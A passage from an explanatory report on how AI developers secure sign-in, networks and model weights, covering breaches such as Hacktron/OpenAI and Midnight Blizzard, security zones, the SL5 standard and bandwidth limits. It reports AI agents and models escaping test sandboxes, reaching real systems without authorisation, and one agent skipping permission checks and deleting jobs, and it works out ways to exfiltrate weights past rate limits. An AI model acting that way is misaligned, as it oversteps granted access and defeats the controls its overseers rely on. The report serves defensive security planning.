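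OpenAI paid a $6,500 reward but specified that it was for the finding on OpenAI's side. Its bounty rules explicitly excluded testing of the forum, understandably, since a company can't easily invite strangers to attack a supplier's servers. The exclusion meant that outsiders who followed the rules had no permission to test a system from which an intruder could reach the monorepo.

The 72 hours run from the start of work on the forum and don't include the months Hacktron had already spent studying AI companies. Claude Opus 4.8 found the flaw in the forum's software but couldn't turn it into a working attack. Anthropic released Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July, and the researchers had a working attack by the next morning. Pedhapati told CBS News that the same job would have taken two to three months without Claude. According to Trent, however, the researchers chose the target and found the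 weakness in the sign-in system themselves.

Trent reports that Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on AI usage for its entire campaign, which also covered products from several other companies. Leaving out salaries, that is within the $10,000 budget that RAND assumes for an attacker at SL2, the level for professional hackers who look for easy targets. The three researchers are more skilled than RAND's typical attacker at that level, but a less skilled team might manage something similar with models like Opus 5.

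Besides making the repair, OpenAI took a quarter of its production engineers off their projects to look for weaknesses after this incident and the Hugging Face break-in. Its president, Greg Brockman, said they found "a number of serious issues", Mint reports. OpenAI also hired Hacktron, which had gained access in this incident, to test its connections with third-party services, according to Zhang in *Partnering with OpenAI*. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* reports that OpenAI plans to quadruple its rewards for critical findings.

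### Comparing the incidents

The October 2026 break-in at WorkOS, a company that sells SSO, is a contrast because its sign-in product didn't fail. A security researcher was testing an AI agent that carries out attacks when the agent escaped its test environment and got into an internal tool that WorkOS's sales teams used to look up customers. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) explains that anyone on the internet could reach the tool's programming interface, and that it accepted a predictable credential meant only for software development. WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools, but not this one, to a platform with better safeguards.

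One weak credential still gave access to several collections of data, because the tool combined records from the sales, customer support and customer messaging systems. The researcher later came forward and confirmed deleting everything the agent had taken. Help Net Security reports that WorkOS has since blocked internet access to all its internally developed tools.

| Incident | Failure | How far it reached | Who noticed first |
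|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Stolen signing key and a missing issuer check | Mailboxes at 22 organisations and of more than 500 people; about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone | The State Department, a customer, after about a month |
| Okta, 2023 | Hijacked sessions | Support files of 134 customers; sessions at 5 of them | A customer, 1Password, within about a day |
| CVE-2025-55241, 2025 | Tokens accepted in the wrong tenant | Potentially almost every Entra ID customer; no known abuse | An outside researcher |
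| Hacktron and OpenAI, 2026 | Sign-in tokens with too much permission | Accounts of people who had used the forum, and OpenAI's monorepo | The intruders, who reported it themselves |
| WorkOS, 2026 | An internal tool with a weak credential of its own | Customer contacts, account histories and excerpts of conversations | An employee, after five days |

The WorkOS case is a reason to keep SSO despite the other four cases. SSO adds a few large risks, but it also removes many small ones. A company that gave every tool its own login would have many more chances to leave a weak credential in one of them.

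None of the five break-ins was first detected by an automatic alarm at the company responsible. Okta's customer noticed within about a day, but the intruder kept access to the support system until 17 October, nearly three weeks after first getting in. A stolen or forged token is hard to spot because its use looks like an employee's ordinary work. Five famous cases are a biased sample, since a break-in that an alarm stops in the first minute rarely makes the news. Even so, a developer that relies on its identity provider's alerts to limit the damage is relying on a safeguard that failed or didn't exist in each of these cases.

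## Designing sign-in so that one failure stays small

Despite these failures, an AI developer has good reasons to keep SSO for most of its systems, because SSO lets it require a hardware key from everyone and remove a departing employee's access in one step. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that by July 2026, phishing-resistant login, which a fake login page can't capture, covered 99.97% of the company's user-device pairs. A company with hundreds of separate logins would struggle to get near that figure.

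Access can be removed automatically. Google's user database is tied to its personnel records, so a person's access changes when they change jobs or leave, as Ward and Beyer explain in *BeyondCorp* (2014). OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* require suppliers to use SSO for every interactive login and to disable a leaver's credentials within one business day.

A single sign-in provider records every login in one place, so the security team has a chance of noticing an account that logs in from two countries within an hour.

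### One identity provider or two

The weight enclave is the zone with the strictest controls and holds the only systems that can read protected weights. If it accepts the company-wide login, anyone who controls the company's identity provider can get into the enclave too. This is the argument for giving the enclave a second, separate identity provider.

The table reuses the invented 1% yearly chance that an intruder compromises a provider. It assumes that compromises of two providers are independent and leaves out every other way an intruder could get in.

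| Arrangement | Chance of losing office systems | Chance of losing weights | Chance of losing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared provider | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two providers, equally hard to compromise | 1% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Two providers, the enclave's ten times harder to compromise | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Enclave requires a login from both providers | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |

If the enclave that holds the weights has its own identity provider, an intruder who compromises one provider doesn't automatically get the systems behind the other. The weights are safer only if the enclave's provider is harder to compromise than the main one, which is realistic if it serves a few dozen people, connects to no outside applications and has no help desk. Requiring both logins protects the weights better still, but then nobody can sign in to the enclave when either provider is down.

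The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that the two identity systems fail independently. Two Entra ID tenants can fail together, since the flaw that Mollema found in 2025 would have let an attacker into almost any tenant. Even two separate providers lose most of their independence if the corporate help desk can reset logins for the enclave or the same laptop administers both.

The second system also creates ongoing work and risk. Staff have to remove each departing employee from both systems, and will sometimes forget. The second system needs its own administrators, whose powerful accounts are attractive targets, and researchers lose time to extra logins. These drawbacks are easier to justify for weights than for research methods. Protecting the code and the chat in the same way would require giving nearly everyone an account with the second provider, which would soon be as exposed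 as the first. A reasonable compromise is SSO for general work, with a separate provider for the enclave and for administrators.

### BeyondCorp and the trusted device

Google's BeyondCorp is the historical model for checking both the user and the device on every request. Google had previously trusted its internal network. Ward and Beyer describe what happens under the new design when an engineer opens the code-review tool, whether from the office or a coffee shop:

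1. The laptop presents a certificate, which identifies the device, to a gateway that stands in front of the company's applications.
2. The gateway doesn't yet know the user, so it sends the engineer to the SSO system. The engineer logs in with two kinds of proof and gets a short-lived token.
3. The gateway checks that the engineer belongs to the engineering group, that Google manages the laptop, and that it trusts both of them enough for this tool.
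4. It repeats the third step for every later request.

An intruder who stole the engineer's password and token would still fail the checks from another computer, because it lacks the certificate. But an intruder who controlled the engineer's laptop would pass every check, as long as Google's records still showed the laptop as healthy.

Those records took a lot of work. A later paper, also called *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), describes an inventory fed by more than 15 sources, with about three million changes a day. A laptop that misses a security update can lose access to sensitive systems within seconds. But repairs and typing errors corrupt the records, and a small number of mismatched entries could lock out hundreds or thousands of employees. Google allowed exceptions for systems that didn't fit, and gave each exception an owner and an expiry date.

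Google also found that people can handle only so many grades of access. It began with four device tiers, but employees couldn't work out which one they needed, according to *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Ladenheim and King, 2019). It then cut the tiers to three: untrusted, basic and highly privileged. An AI developer will be tempted to define a grade for every kind of experiment, but its employees would probably have the same trouble choosing one.

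To avoid disrupting work, Google first simulated the new network rules on each device and logged what they would have blocked. It started enforcing them on a device only after more than 99.99% of its traffic had complied for 30 days. Researchers' habits are less predictable than a finance department's, so a trial period like this seems even more useful for them.

### Making a stolen login less useful

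Hardware security keys are the place to start. A key produces a signature that works only for the real site's address, so a fake login page collects nothing useful. OpenAI uses YubiKeys, a common brand, internally, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Hardware keys defeat stolen and guessed passwords, but they don't help when a caller talks the help desk into replacing a "lost" key, or on accounts missed by a rule requiring keys. Microsoft had 0.03% of its user and device combinations left to cover, which would be 60 in a company with 200,000.

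They also don't protect the session after login, so **device-bound tokens** come next. In Google's version for Chrome, the browser creates a key pair and the computer's security chip protects the private key. The website can then ask for proof that the user is still on the same device, as Rubery explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*. A cookie copied to another computer can't supply that proof. In May 2026 Google turned the feature on by default for business customers who use Chrome on Windows, according to its *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Malware on the researcher's laptop can still use the session there, and the command-line tools researchers use to reach clusters need a separate solution.

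Each token should also have **one audience and a narrow scope**. OpenAI made roughly this repair to its help forum's tokens after the Hacktron break-in. These limits work only if the receiving systems check them. Microsoft said in an undated progress report that one hardened software library checks 90% of the tokens Entra ID issues for the company's own applications. Teams no longer have to get the checks right themselves, but a flaw in the library would affect them all. Even with these checks, a thief can still use a stolen token on the one system it was meant for.

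**Short lifetimes** limit how long a thief can use a stolen token. If a token lasts *L* hours and a thief copies it at a random moment, it has *L*/2 hours left on average, which is four hours for an eight-hour token and half an hour for a one-hour token. Neither lifetime would have stopped the AI agent that needed only five minutes to steal data. Short lifetimes also make outages worse. If expiry times are evenly spread and the identity provider fails for *D* hours, about *D*/*L* of the people at work lose access, or everyone if *D* is at least *L*. A one-hour outage would lock out about one person in eight if tokens last eight hours, and everyone if they last one hour. Osborn and colleagues report that Google gives the shortest-lived credentials to the devices it trusts most, because those can open the most sensitive data. Staff on ordinary devices face fewer interruptions.

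The system should require a fresh login for a few actions, such as granting access to weights or changing the sign-in rules, even if the user has just logged in. An intruder with a hijacked session could then read the repository but couldn't add a new administrator. An intruder on a researcher's laptop could still wait for the researcher to touch their security key and misuse that approval. Frequent requests make this easier because people stop reading them.

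### Separate accounts and machines for administrators

An administrator should have an ordinary account for email and chat, and a separate administrative account that has no mailbox and works only on a dedicated machine. A malicious attachment can then compromise the ordinary account without giving the intruder any administrator rights. In the attack graph, this removes the arrows from everyday machines to powerful accounts. Changes of this kind dominated the later rounds of Heat-ray.

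Google required its highly privileged devices for certain sensitive actions. Microsoft had moved higher-risk users to locked-down virtual desktops by November 2025, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). A virtual desktop runs on a remote server and appears in a window on the user's own computer. It is easier to hand out than a second laptop, but less secure if the user opens it from an everyday machine, because an attacker who controls that machine may be able to watch the window and type into it.

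Neither arrangement stops a dishonest administrator, who has the right account and the right machine. The remedy is to give no single administrator power over everything.

### Midnight Blizzard and the forgotten test tenant

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed a break-in by Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. It began in late November 2023 in a place with no valuable data, an old tenant that Microsoft had used for testing. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) and the company's other statements describe how the intruders got from there to its source code:

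- An old account in the test tenant had a guessable password and no second login check.
- From that account, the intruders could take control of an old test application.
- The application had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment, and the intruders used it to give applications of their own the right to read mailboxes.
- The mailboxes they read belonged to senior leaders and to staff in security, legal and other departments. Some of the emails contained passwords and keys.

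Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January, about six weeks after it began. A week later, Microsoft (2024) said it had no evidence that the intruders had reached source code. In March, it reported that they had used information from the stolen email to get into some source code repositories and internal systems.

The test and corporate tenants were already separate in name, but the application connected them. A second login check would have made the old account much harder to enter, but the application would still have had access to the corporate environment, which another intruder could have used. Separation therefore has to cover applications and their permissions as well as accounts. A simple rule is that a more protected tenant may control a less protected one, never the reverse. If test results have to reach production, an account on the production side can fetch them.

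An AI developer needs at least three tenants, one each for public, corporate and research identities. The research tenant should accept none of the millions of public accounts that customers create, and it shouldn't automatically accept corporate administrators. This stops an intruder from using a customer's or corporate administrator's account to get research access. Separate tenants can't stop employees from emailing each other a password for the research cluster, and the Midnight Blizzard attack showed that intruders can use credentials they find in email.

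Having more tenants also makes it easier to overlook one. Microsoft now advises companies to list and classify every tenant they own. By July 2026 it had removed 1.4 million of its own unused applications, and it reported "cross-boundary credential isolation" of 98.7%. Presumably, the remaining 1.3% of the credentials it counted still worked across a boundary that should have blocked them. The figure is Microsoft's own, but the fact that this small share remained after more than two years of well-funded work suggests that the last few connections are hard to remove.

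### Signing keys and emergency accounts

An identity provider should keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs tokens on request and never releases the key. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft has moved all its token-signing keys into such modules or into isolated virtual machines, and now replaces the keys automatically. Isolation would make it much harder for an intruder like Storm-0558 to steal a key, and automatic replacement would stop a key from 2016 from working in 2023. But an intruder who controls the service that requests signatures can still get false tokens signed for as long as the access lasts.

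A developer that buys its identity service has to rely on the vendor for this protection. It can ask how the vendor stores and replaces keys, and it can require more than the vendor's token for access to the weight enclave.

All these measures give a company more ways to lock itself out, so it needs **emergency accounts** that work when SSO is down. In its guidance for Entra ID, Microsoft includes a case in which every top administrator needs approval to activate the role and nobody is active to approve it. It recommends the following:

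- Create at least two emergency accounts that don't depend on any other identity provider.
- Give them a different login method from the one that administrators normally use.
- Keep the credentials in fireproof safes in separate places.
- Send an alert every time someone uses one of the accounts, and test them at least every 90 days.

Microsoft also recommends exempting these accounts from rules that might block a login and making them permanent top administrators. That makes them about the most dangerous accounts in the company, and their security depends largely on the safes and the alerts. The corporate accounts shouldn't give access to the weight enclave, which can have its own emergency accounts.

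Google prepared for a different failure, in which the system that evaluates devices malfunctions and locks out the people who would repair it. A very small group of maintainers can replay the log of inventory changes up to a point when the records were still correct.

### Two designs for research

Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, is one of the few research clusters whose access design has been published in detail. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes a design intended to let university researchers log in easily without giving them a way into the machine's controls.

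Researchers use federated login, so their own university confirms who they are. An identity broker then checks that they belong to an approved project and issues a short-lived token for a particular role. To use the command line, they also get a temporary certificate. A project leader can invite researchers, but researchers can't invite anyone else, and all access ends when the project does. Someone who leaves the university can no longer log in, even if nobody in Bristol knows they have left.

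People from companies and government bodies, including the UK's AI Safety Institute, can't use the university federation, so they log in through a separate "Identity Provider of Last Resort" that the Isambard team manages. The team presumably has to find out some other way when these people leave, so a few accounts could be forgotten.

The roughly 20 administrators sign in through a third provider with hardware keys and reach the machine through a separate management network. No administrator role covers every service. People outside the Isambard team can use a kill switch to cut off one user or, in an extreme case, everybody.

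The three providers still all connect to the identity broker, which issues tokens for both researchers and administrators. An attacker who controlled the broker could probably impersonate either group, although the management network has further checks. The evidence that the design works is also mostly about convenience. Alam and colleagues tested it with 45 trainees at a workshop and were pleased with the result, but they report no simulated attack, and an independent security assessment had not yet been done. They also found that the division into zones can confuse people and will be harder to manage as the service grows. These problems would be worse for a frontier developer, because its researchers share one body of code, whereas Isambard's users work in separate projects.

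OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a design that relied more on a single identity system, Entra ID, which also assessed how risky each new session looked. A tool called AccessManager sent access requests to the people authorised to approve them. Access to storage holding model weights needed more than one approver, and permission to use sensitive resources expired unless renewed. GPT-4 suggested narrower roles to people who might otherwise have asked for broad ones, and humans checked its suggestions.

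OpenAI and Isambard both grant roles that expire. Isambard's designers also published how administrators log in. OpenAI didn't disclose whether its research systems had their own tenant or whether their administrators used a separate identity provider, so outsiders can't tell from its post how far a compromise of its corporate login would have spread.

The design has since changed. OpenAI's identity team now protects weights across several cloud environments, according to an undated job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident, the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and reduced standing privileges, meaning access that people or programs hold all the time. OpenAI had described expiring permissions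 two years earlier, but it still had permanent ones to cut.

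## Dividing networks and compute into zones, with model weights in the strictest

Dividing networks and compute into zones limits how far an intruder can get after sign-in controls fail, because most of the connections the intruder would need don't exist. The boundaries also hinder researchers, so a developer has to choose carefully where to put the strict ones.

### Six zones

One workable plan for an AI developer has six zones.

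| Zone | What it holds | What may leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | The website, customer accounts and the interface that customers' programs call | Answers to customers; customers' prompts, which go to the model |
| Office systems | Laptops, email, chat and documents | Ordinary internet traffic, with the usual filters |
| Code | The monorepo and the build tools | Reviewed code for the other zones |
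| Ordinary experiments | Small or published models and less sensitive data | Results and logs for staff |
| High-risk evaluations | Test tools and practice targets for models that may behave dangerously | Prompts to the model under test; test records, after a check |
| Weight enclave | Protected weights and the programs that train, run or study them | Model outputs, scores and logs, at a limited rate |

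Six zones have 30 possible one-way connections between them. Most are never needed, such as those from the customer website to the code repository or from evaluations to email.

Researchers can try many ideas on small models that nobody would bother to steal, so a lot of daily work can stay in the ordinary experiment zone.

The weight enclave is strict to protect the weights from intruders, and the evaluation zone is strict to contain a model that staff may have asked to attack computer systems, often with its usual safeguards turned off. The test tools and the model's weights should therefore be in separate zones, so that a model that breaks out of its test isn't in the same zone as its own weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar arrangement that the company asks of outside testers. By default, the test environment may connect only to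 the interface through which the model answers, and the keys to that interface stay outside the environment.

Under this plan, the researcher who wanted to improve a model's mathematics would write the code on a laptop and try it on a small model in the ordinary experiment zone. For the full-size test, the code would go into the enclave, where the checkpoint is stored. The new checkpoint would stay there, and the researcher would get back scores and logs.

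An intruder on the researcher's laptop could no longer open the checkpoint directly, but could still read the code, documents and colleagues' results, which contain many of the company's algorithmic secrets. They could also submit a job that copies weights into its log file. The enclave therefore has to control who logs in, which code enters and how much data leaves.

A company could divide its systems further, but too many zones would confuse people, as Google's four device tiers did.

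### What must fail at each boundary

| Boundary | What keeps the two sides apart | What must fail for an intruder to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The operating system hides each program's files and processes from the others on the same machine | The core of the operating system that both sides share, or the limits on what the container may do |
| Virtual machine | Each side has its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor divides the hardware | The hypervisor, or the chip that both sides share |
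| Cluster | Each side has its own group of machines and its own scheduler | A network rule, or the security of an account that administers both |
| Cloud account | Each side has its own administrators, permissions and storage at the cloud provider | A permission that reaches across accounts, the master account above both, or the provider's own security |
| Separate hardware | Each side has its own machines and network equipment | The checks on a permitted connection, the security of a shared administrator, or the protection of the equipment from tampering |
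| Air gap | No network connects the zone to anything outside | The checks on people, discs and equipment that go in and out, or the company's belief that no connection exists |

These boundaries work best together. Containers and virtual machines separate programs that may run on the same computer, while clusters and cloud accounts mostly separate the people and permissions that control those programs. A second container on the same machine adds little protection, because one flaw in the shared operating system can defeat both. A virtual machine in a separate cloud account is better, because an intruder probably needs both a hypervisor flaw and a permissions mistake.

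The control catalogue of the US standards body NIST, which the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* quotes, rates hardware-enforced separation as stronger than software-enforced separation. Hardware separation costs more and takes longer to change, so it makes sense to reserve it for the strictest zones. Containers start in seconds and are adequate for ordinary experiments with nothing valuable nearby. High-risk evaluations need at least virtual machines, preferably on dedicated hardware. The weight enclave needs separate hardware, its own identity provider and, if it is in a cloud, its own cloud account.

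Isolation depends on correct configuration as well as the type of boundary. In summer 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. Among evaluations run inside its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used various configuration mistakes, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. This is one company's check of its own records, but it suggests that a stronger type of boundary would have left much of the problem in place. Anthropic has since moved its high-risk cyber evaluations to stronger isolation, and it now has unreleased models try to break out of its virtual machines.

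### Blocking connections by default

Under default-deny networking, a zone refuses every connection except those on a list of permitted ones. The alternative is to allow every connection except those on a list of forbidden ones. The difference matters most when somebody forgets an entry, because an omission from the permitted list makes a researcher's job fail and the researcher reports it, while an omission from the forbidden list leaves a path open that probably nobody notices.

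The rule has to cover outgoing connections as well as incoming ones, because a thief has to send the stolen data somewhere. Egress control limits where data may be sent from a zone and how fast. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default as part of a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy for that effort. Their work covered far more than network rules, but the number gives some idea of how much a company has to change if it tightens its boundaries late. Blocking outgoing traffic is easier before researchers have written thousands of jobs that download things from the internet.

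The permitted connections then become the most likely way out. The sandbox that OpenAI's models escaped in July allowed only one connection, to an internal service for software packages. The next section covers services like that, which many zones need.

A zone's rules may also be written down but not enforced. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from an outside partner's test environment. Somebody had left internet access open by mistake, and the models had been told that they had none. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It now wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The simplest check is to try connecting to an outside address from inside the zone and confirm that the attempt fails.

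**It must also be impossible to change a zone's boundary from inside the zone.** If the firewall rules for the experiment cluster are in a monorepo file that any researcher can edit, and changes take effect without review, an intruder with one researcher's account can open the cluster to the internet by adding a line. In the attack graph, this is an arrow from every researcher's account to the firewall. The rules should instead be in a separate administrative zone that nobody can log in to from the cluster, and people who don't depend on the cluster should approve changes. Bandwidth limits, monitoring and the list of approved programs should be protected in the same way.

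An incident inside Anthropic shows the danger on a smaller scale. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with a setting that skips permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. The checks failed because the agent could start a copy of itself without them. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident.

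### The SL5 standard

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier, published version 0.1 of its standard for reaching SL5, the strictest of RAND's security levels. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It thanks the head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head of security at Anthropic for their contributions, but says they don't necessarily endorse the whole standard.

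The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and is mainly for a developer whose AI systems are close to doing AI research without people. Such a developer would get much of a model's value from using it internally, which makes it easier to cut the model off from the internet.

The design has two layers. The outer one, the SL5 network, is air-gapped and holds research code, experiments and staff workstations. It can span several sites, including offices, if encrypted links join them. Each link needs two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. The inner layer consists of the weight enclaves, whose systems do training, fine-tuning, inference (running a finished model) and research into a model's internal workings.

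A new piece of research code would pass through the two layers like this:

1. A researcher or an AI model writes the code and tries it in a confined environment in the outer network.
2. If the code needs the protected weights, staff test and evaluate it and then sign it cryptographically.
3. The AI chips in the enclave check the signature and refuse to run unsigned code.
4. The results leave the enclave through a link whose speed is limited by hardware.
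5. Anything too large for that link, such as a copy of the weights for another site, travels on encrypted physical media under guard.

Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. This blocks the intruder on the researcher's laptop, unless the intruder can get a malicious job through testing and signing. It also rules out one of the most common ways of doing research, which is to run a few lines, look at the result and decide what to try next.

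An intruder may be able to get around signing by combining several approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. To prevent this, the chip could accept only approved sequences, or developers could merge the operations into larger blocks and verify each block as a whole. The task force lists the feasibility of such measures for training and research as an open question.

The standard also treats the AI chip as a separate zone. Data would reach the chip encrypted, and the host computer could not read the chip's memory, even if an intruder fully controlled the host. Current products offer weaker protection. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it depends partly on the host's main processor, and commercial designs generally don't try to withstand physical attacks.

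The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding against radio signals and no wireless devices. At least two vetted people must be present at all times. The section on defence organisations describes how governments run such places.

Training needs data from outside, so some data must cross the air gap. New data first goes to a physically separate staging area, where programs screen it for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, and people review what the programs flag. The task force concedes that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Such an attacker may therefore be able to influence a model inside the network without logging in.

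The standard covers only internal use, and the public can't reach anything in the SL5 network. A company that also sells access to the same model therefore needs a copy of the weights outside the network, under weaker protection. That copy would be the obvious target for a thief who only wants the weights.

### Bandwidth limits in numbers

The limit on outgoing data works because weights are so large. Copying two terabytes of weights at 1 gigabit per second takes about 4.4 hours.

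| Speed of the link | 2 terabytes of weights | 50 megabytes of code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 0.4 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 4 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 40 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 6.7 minutes |

Limiting outbound bandwidth from the zone that holds the model weights gives the security team more time to notice a theft. An intruder could copy the weights out overnight at 1 gigabit per second, but would need more than two weeks at 10 megabits per second.

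The same limit does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets. A link of 10 megabits per second can carry 108 gigabytes a day, enough for 2,160 copies of that code. To make one copy take a whole day, the company would have to slow the link to about 4,600 bits per second, slower than a 1990s telephone modem, and even then a short description of the central idea could get out in seconds.

The lowest workable limit depends on how much data has to leave. At four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), 10 megabits per second carries about 300,000 tokens a second, enough for 6,000 conversations at 50 tokens a second each. That might suit a research staff, but a public service with hundreds of millions of users needs far more. The standard suggests reducing the output before it leaves, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning or by sending totals instead of individual results.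 It doesn't recommend a speed, and it warns that rate limiting fails unless the necessary output is much smaller than the weights.

In practice, 18.5 days may be too generous an estimate, for three reasons.

The first is compression. Developers often store weights as 16-bit numbers, and rounding them to 4 bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size. The model usually still works, though somewhat less well. The intruder would have to compress the weights inside the enclave, which is harder if only signed code runs there.

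An intruder can also steal data slowly to avoid attention. Theft at a tenth of the link's capacity takes ten times as long but is much harder to distinguish from ordinary results. Alarms that react only to sudden peaks would miss it, so the company should also track how much data each job and account sends over months.

The most serious problem arises when a network has several exits. If a company limits each of its five exits to 10 megabits per second, an intruder who controls all five can send a different part of the weights file through each, for a total of 50 megabits per second.

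| Theft of 2 terabytes, with each exit limited to 10 megabits per second | Time needed |
|---|---|
| One exit at full speed | 18.5 days |
| One exit at a tenth of full speed | 185 days |
| One exit at a tenth of full speed, weights compressed to a quarter | 46 days |
| One exit at full speed, weights compressed to a quarter | 4.6 days |
| Five exits at full speed | 3.7 days |
| Five exits at full speed, weights compressed to a quarter | 22 hours |

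The delay helps only if someone detects the theft in time. The State Department took about a month to notice Storm-0558 in its email, and Microsoft took about six weeks to notice Midnight Blizzard. Weights leaving at full speed for 18 days should be easier to spot than someone reading email. But a company that took six weeks to notice could still lose the weights in all of these cases except the uncompressed theft at a tenth of full speed, and perhaps the compressed theft at that speed.

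Some routes out of a zone are easy to overlook. In a cloud, a program may be able to copy a file from one customer's storage to another's without the data passing through the network link the company has limited. Backups and monitoring services may have their own links. Someone with physical access can carry out two terabytes on a pocket-sized drive.

A limit at one site also doesn't protect copies held elsewhere. Anthropic's main models run on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through its own service. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage teams had to include teams at those three companies. Whether or not that is right, a developer that rents computers has to trust the provider's staff and security, or use chips that hide the weights from the provider with encryption.

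### What Anthropic has disclosed about its own limits

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still lists egress bandwidth limits among ten controls that protect its weights. According to the blog commentary on the report, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten and didn't say which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have known gaps. Anthropic's public accounts also don't give the maximum speed the limits allow. Two weeks after the report, the company disclosed that its clusters block outgoing traffic by default, which restricts where data can go rather than how fast.

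The limits were new in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) called them preliminary and experimental. The company expected eventually to set the speed so low that even an intruder who had otherwise badly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal weights before anyone noticed. It also thought it might one day have to move weights to air-gapped networks, and saw the limits as preparation for that. Anthropic reported that setting a limit at any speed required it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect intruders.

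By February 2026, Anthropic described the effect more modestly, saying that the limits made the theft of several terabytes slower and easier to detect. None of these accounts reports that the company has reached the goal it set in 2025.

Other controls on the list cover some of the gaps. One blocks writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter, which addresses the hidden route out through transfers between storage accounts. Another blocks operations on sensitive resources if the request comes from an unapproved network, so a stolen token won't work from the thief's own computer. Employees also need a second person's approval to access weights.

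Anthropic doesn't claim that these measures would stop a state that targets it specifically, and it wrote in the August report that no frontier developer could stop one. It also doesn't claim to protect against what it calls sophisticated insiders, people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. In the risk report, Anthropic expects the problem to grow as it adds computers from more providers, some with less mature security than others. Each new provider may also add another route by which weights could leave.

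### Starting early, and the doubts

The case for preparing for SL5 now is that, although a company can change a firewall rule in an afternoon, it takes years to build a shielded data centre or design a new security feature into a chip. If a developer waits until its model is valuable enough for a leading state to make stealing it a priority, neither will be ready in time.

Nevo, who also worked on RAND's report on model weights, applies this argument to US government policy in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states, and wants the government to develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them. In Nevo's view, this preparation doesn't slow AI research, because nobody has to work inside the strict zones yet.

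Nevo doesn't expect companies to do this alone. A company bears only part of the harm if its model is stolen or corrupted, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. The proposal therefore starts with small government-backed sites that run finished models, followed by full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. Starting with finished models makes sense because running a model produces mostly text, while training requires large data transfers and constant code changes.

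The cost of building is easier to estimate than the effect on research. A researcher in an air-gapped office can't look something up on the internet or install a new package without waiting for someone to bring it in. Training across several sites may become impossible, because the standard forbids direct network links between enclaves. The task force's only suggestion is to carry updates between sites on physical media once a day. It calls this speculative and is asking for better ideas.

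According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company proposed in February 2026 to simulate its main work on isolated networks at a very small scale and see how much productivity it lost. In May, it postponed the first phase to September to free people for other security work. Early discussions had also left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the one to two years in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

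In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much productivity was lost, though it had paid little attention to physical security. It hasn't published the measurements, which would be more useful to other developers than any general estimate. It also plans to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future", which is where Nevo suggested starting.

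Anthropic's doubts in May don't contradict the task force, whose target of 2028 or 2029 is mostly later than the period the company was considering. But if both are right, models may become worth a top-priority theft before the strict zones are ready. That is a reason to build the useful parts first. Developers can set up default-deny networking, a small enclave with few users and a hardware limit on outgoing data before they have a shielded building.

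Even a finished SL5 system might not keep weights in active use from a leading state. Stored weights can stay encrypted, but chips have to decrypt them to compute with them, thousands of times a second and on thousands of chips. A state can bribe or threaten the people who make or repair those chips, and some of the experts RAND interviewed thought no system could seriously hinder such a state's best operations. The task force doesn't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether long-distance links can be made safe.

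Better hardware would remove some of these opportunities. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked what the field should work on. They ranked protecting weights, code and data inside the hardware while in use fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. Neither measure helps if an authorised insider approves malicious code.

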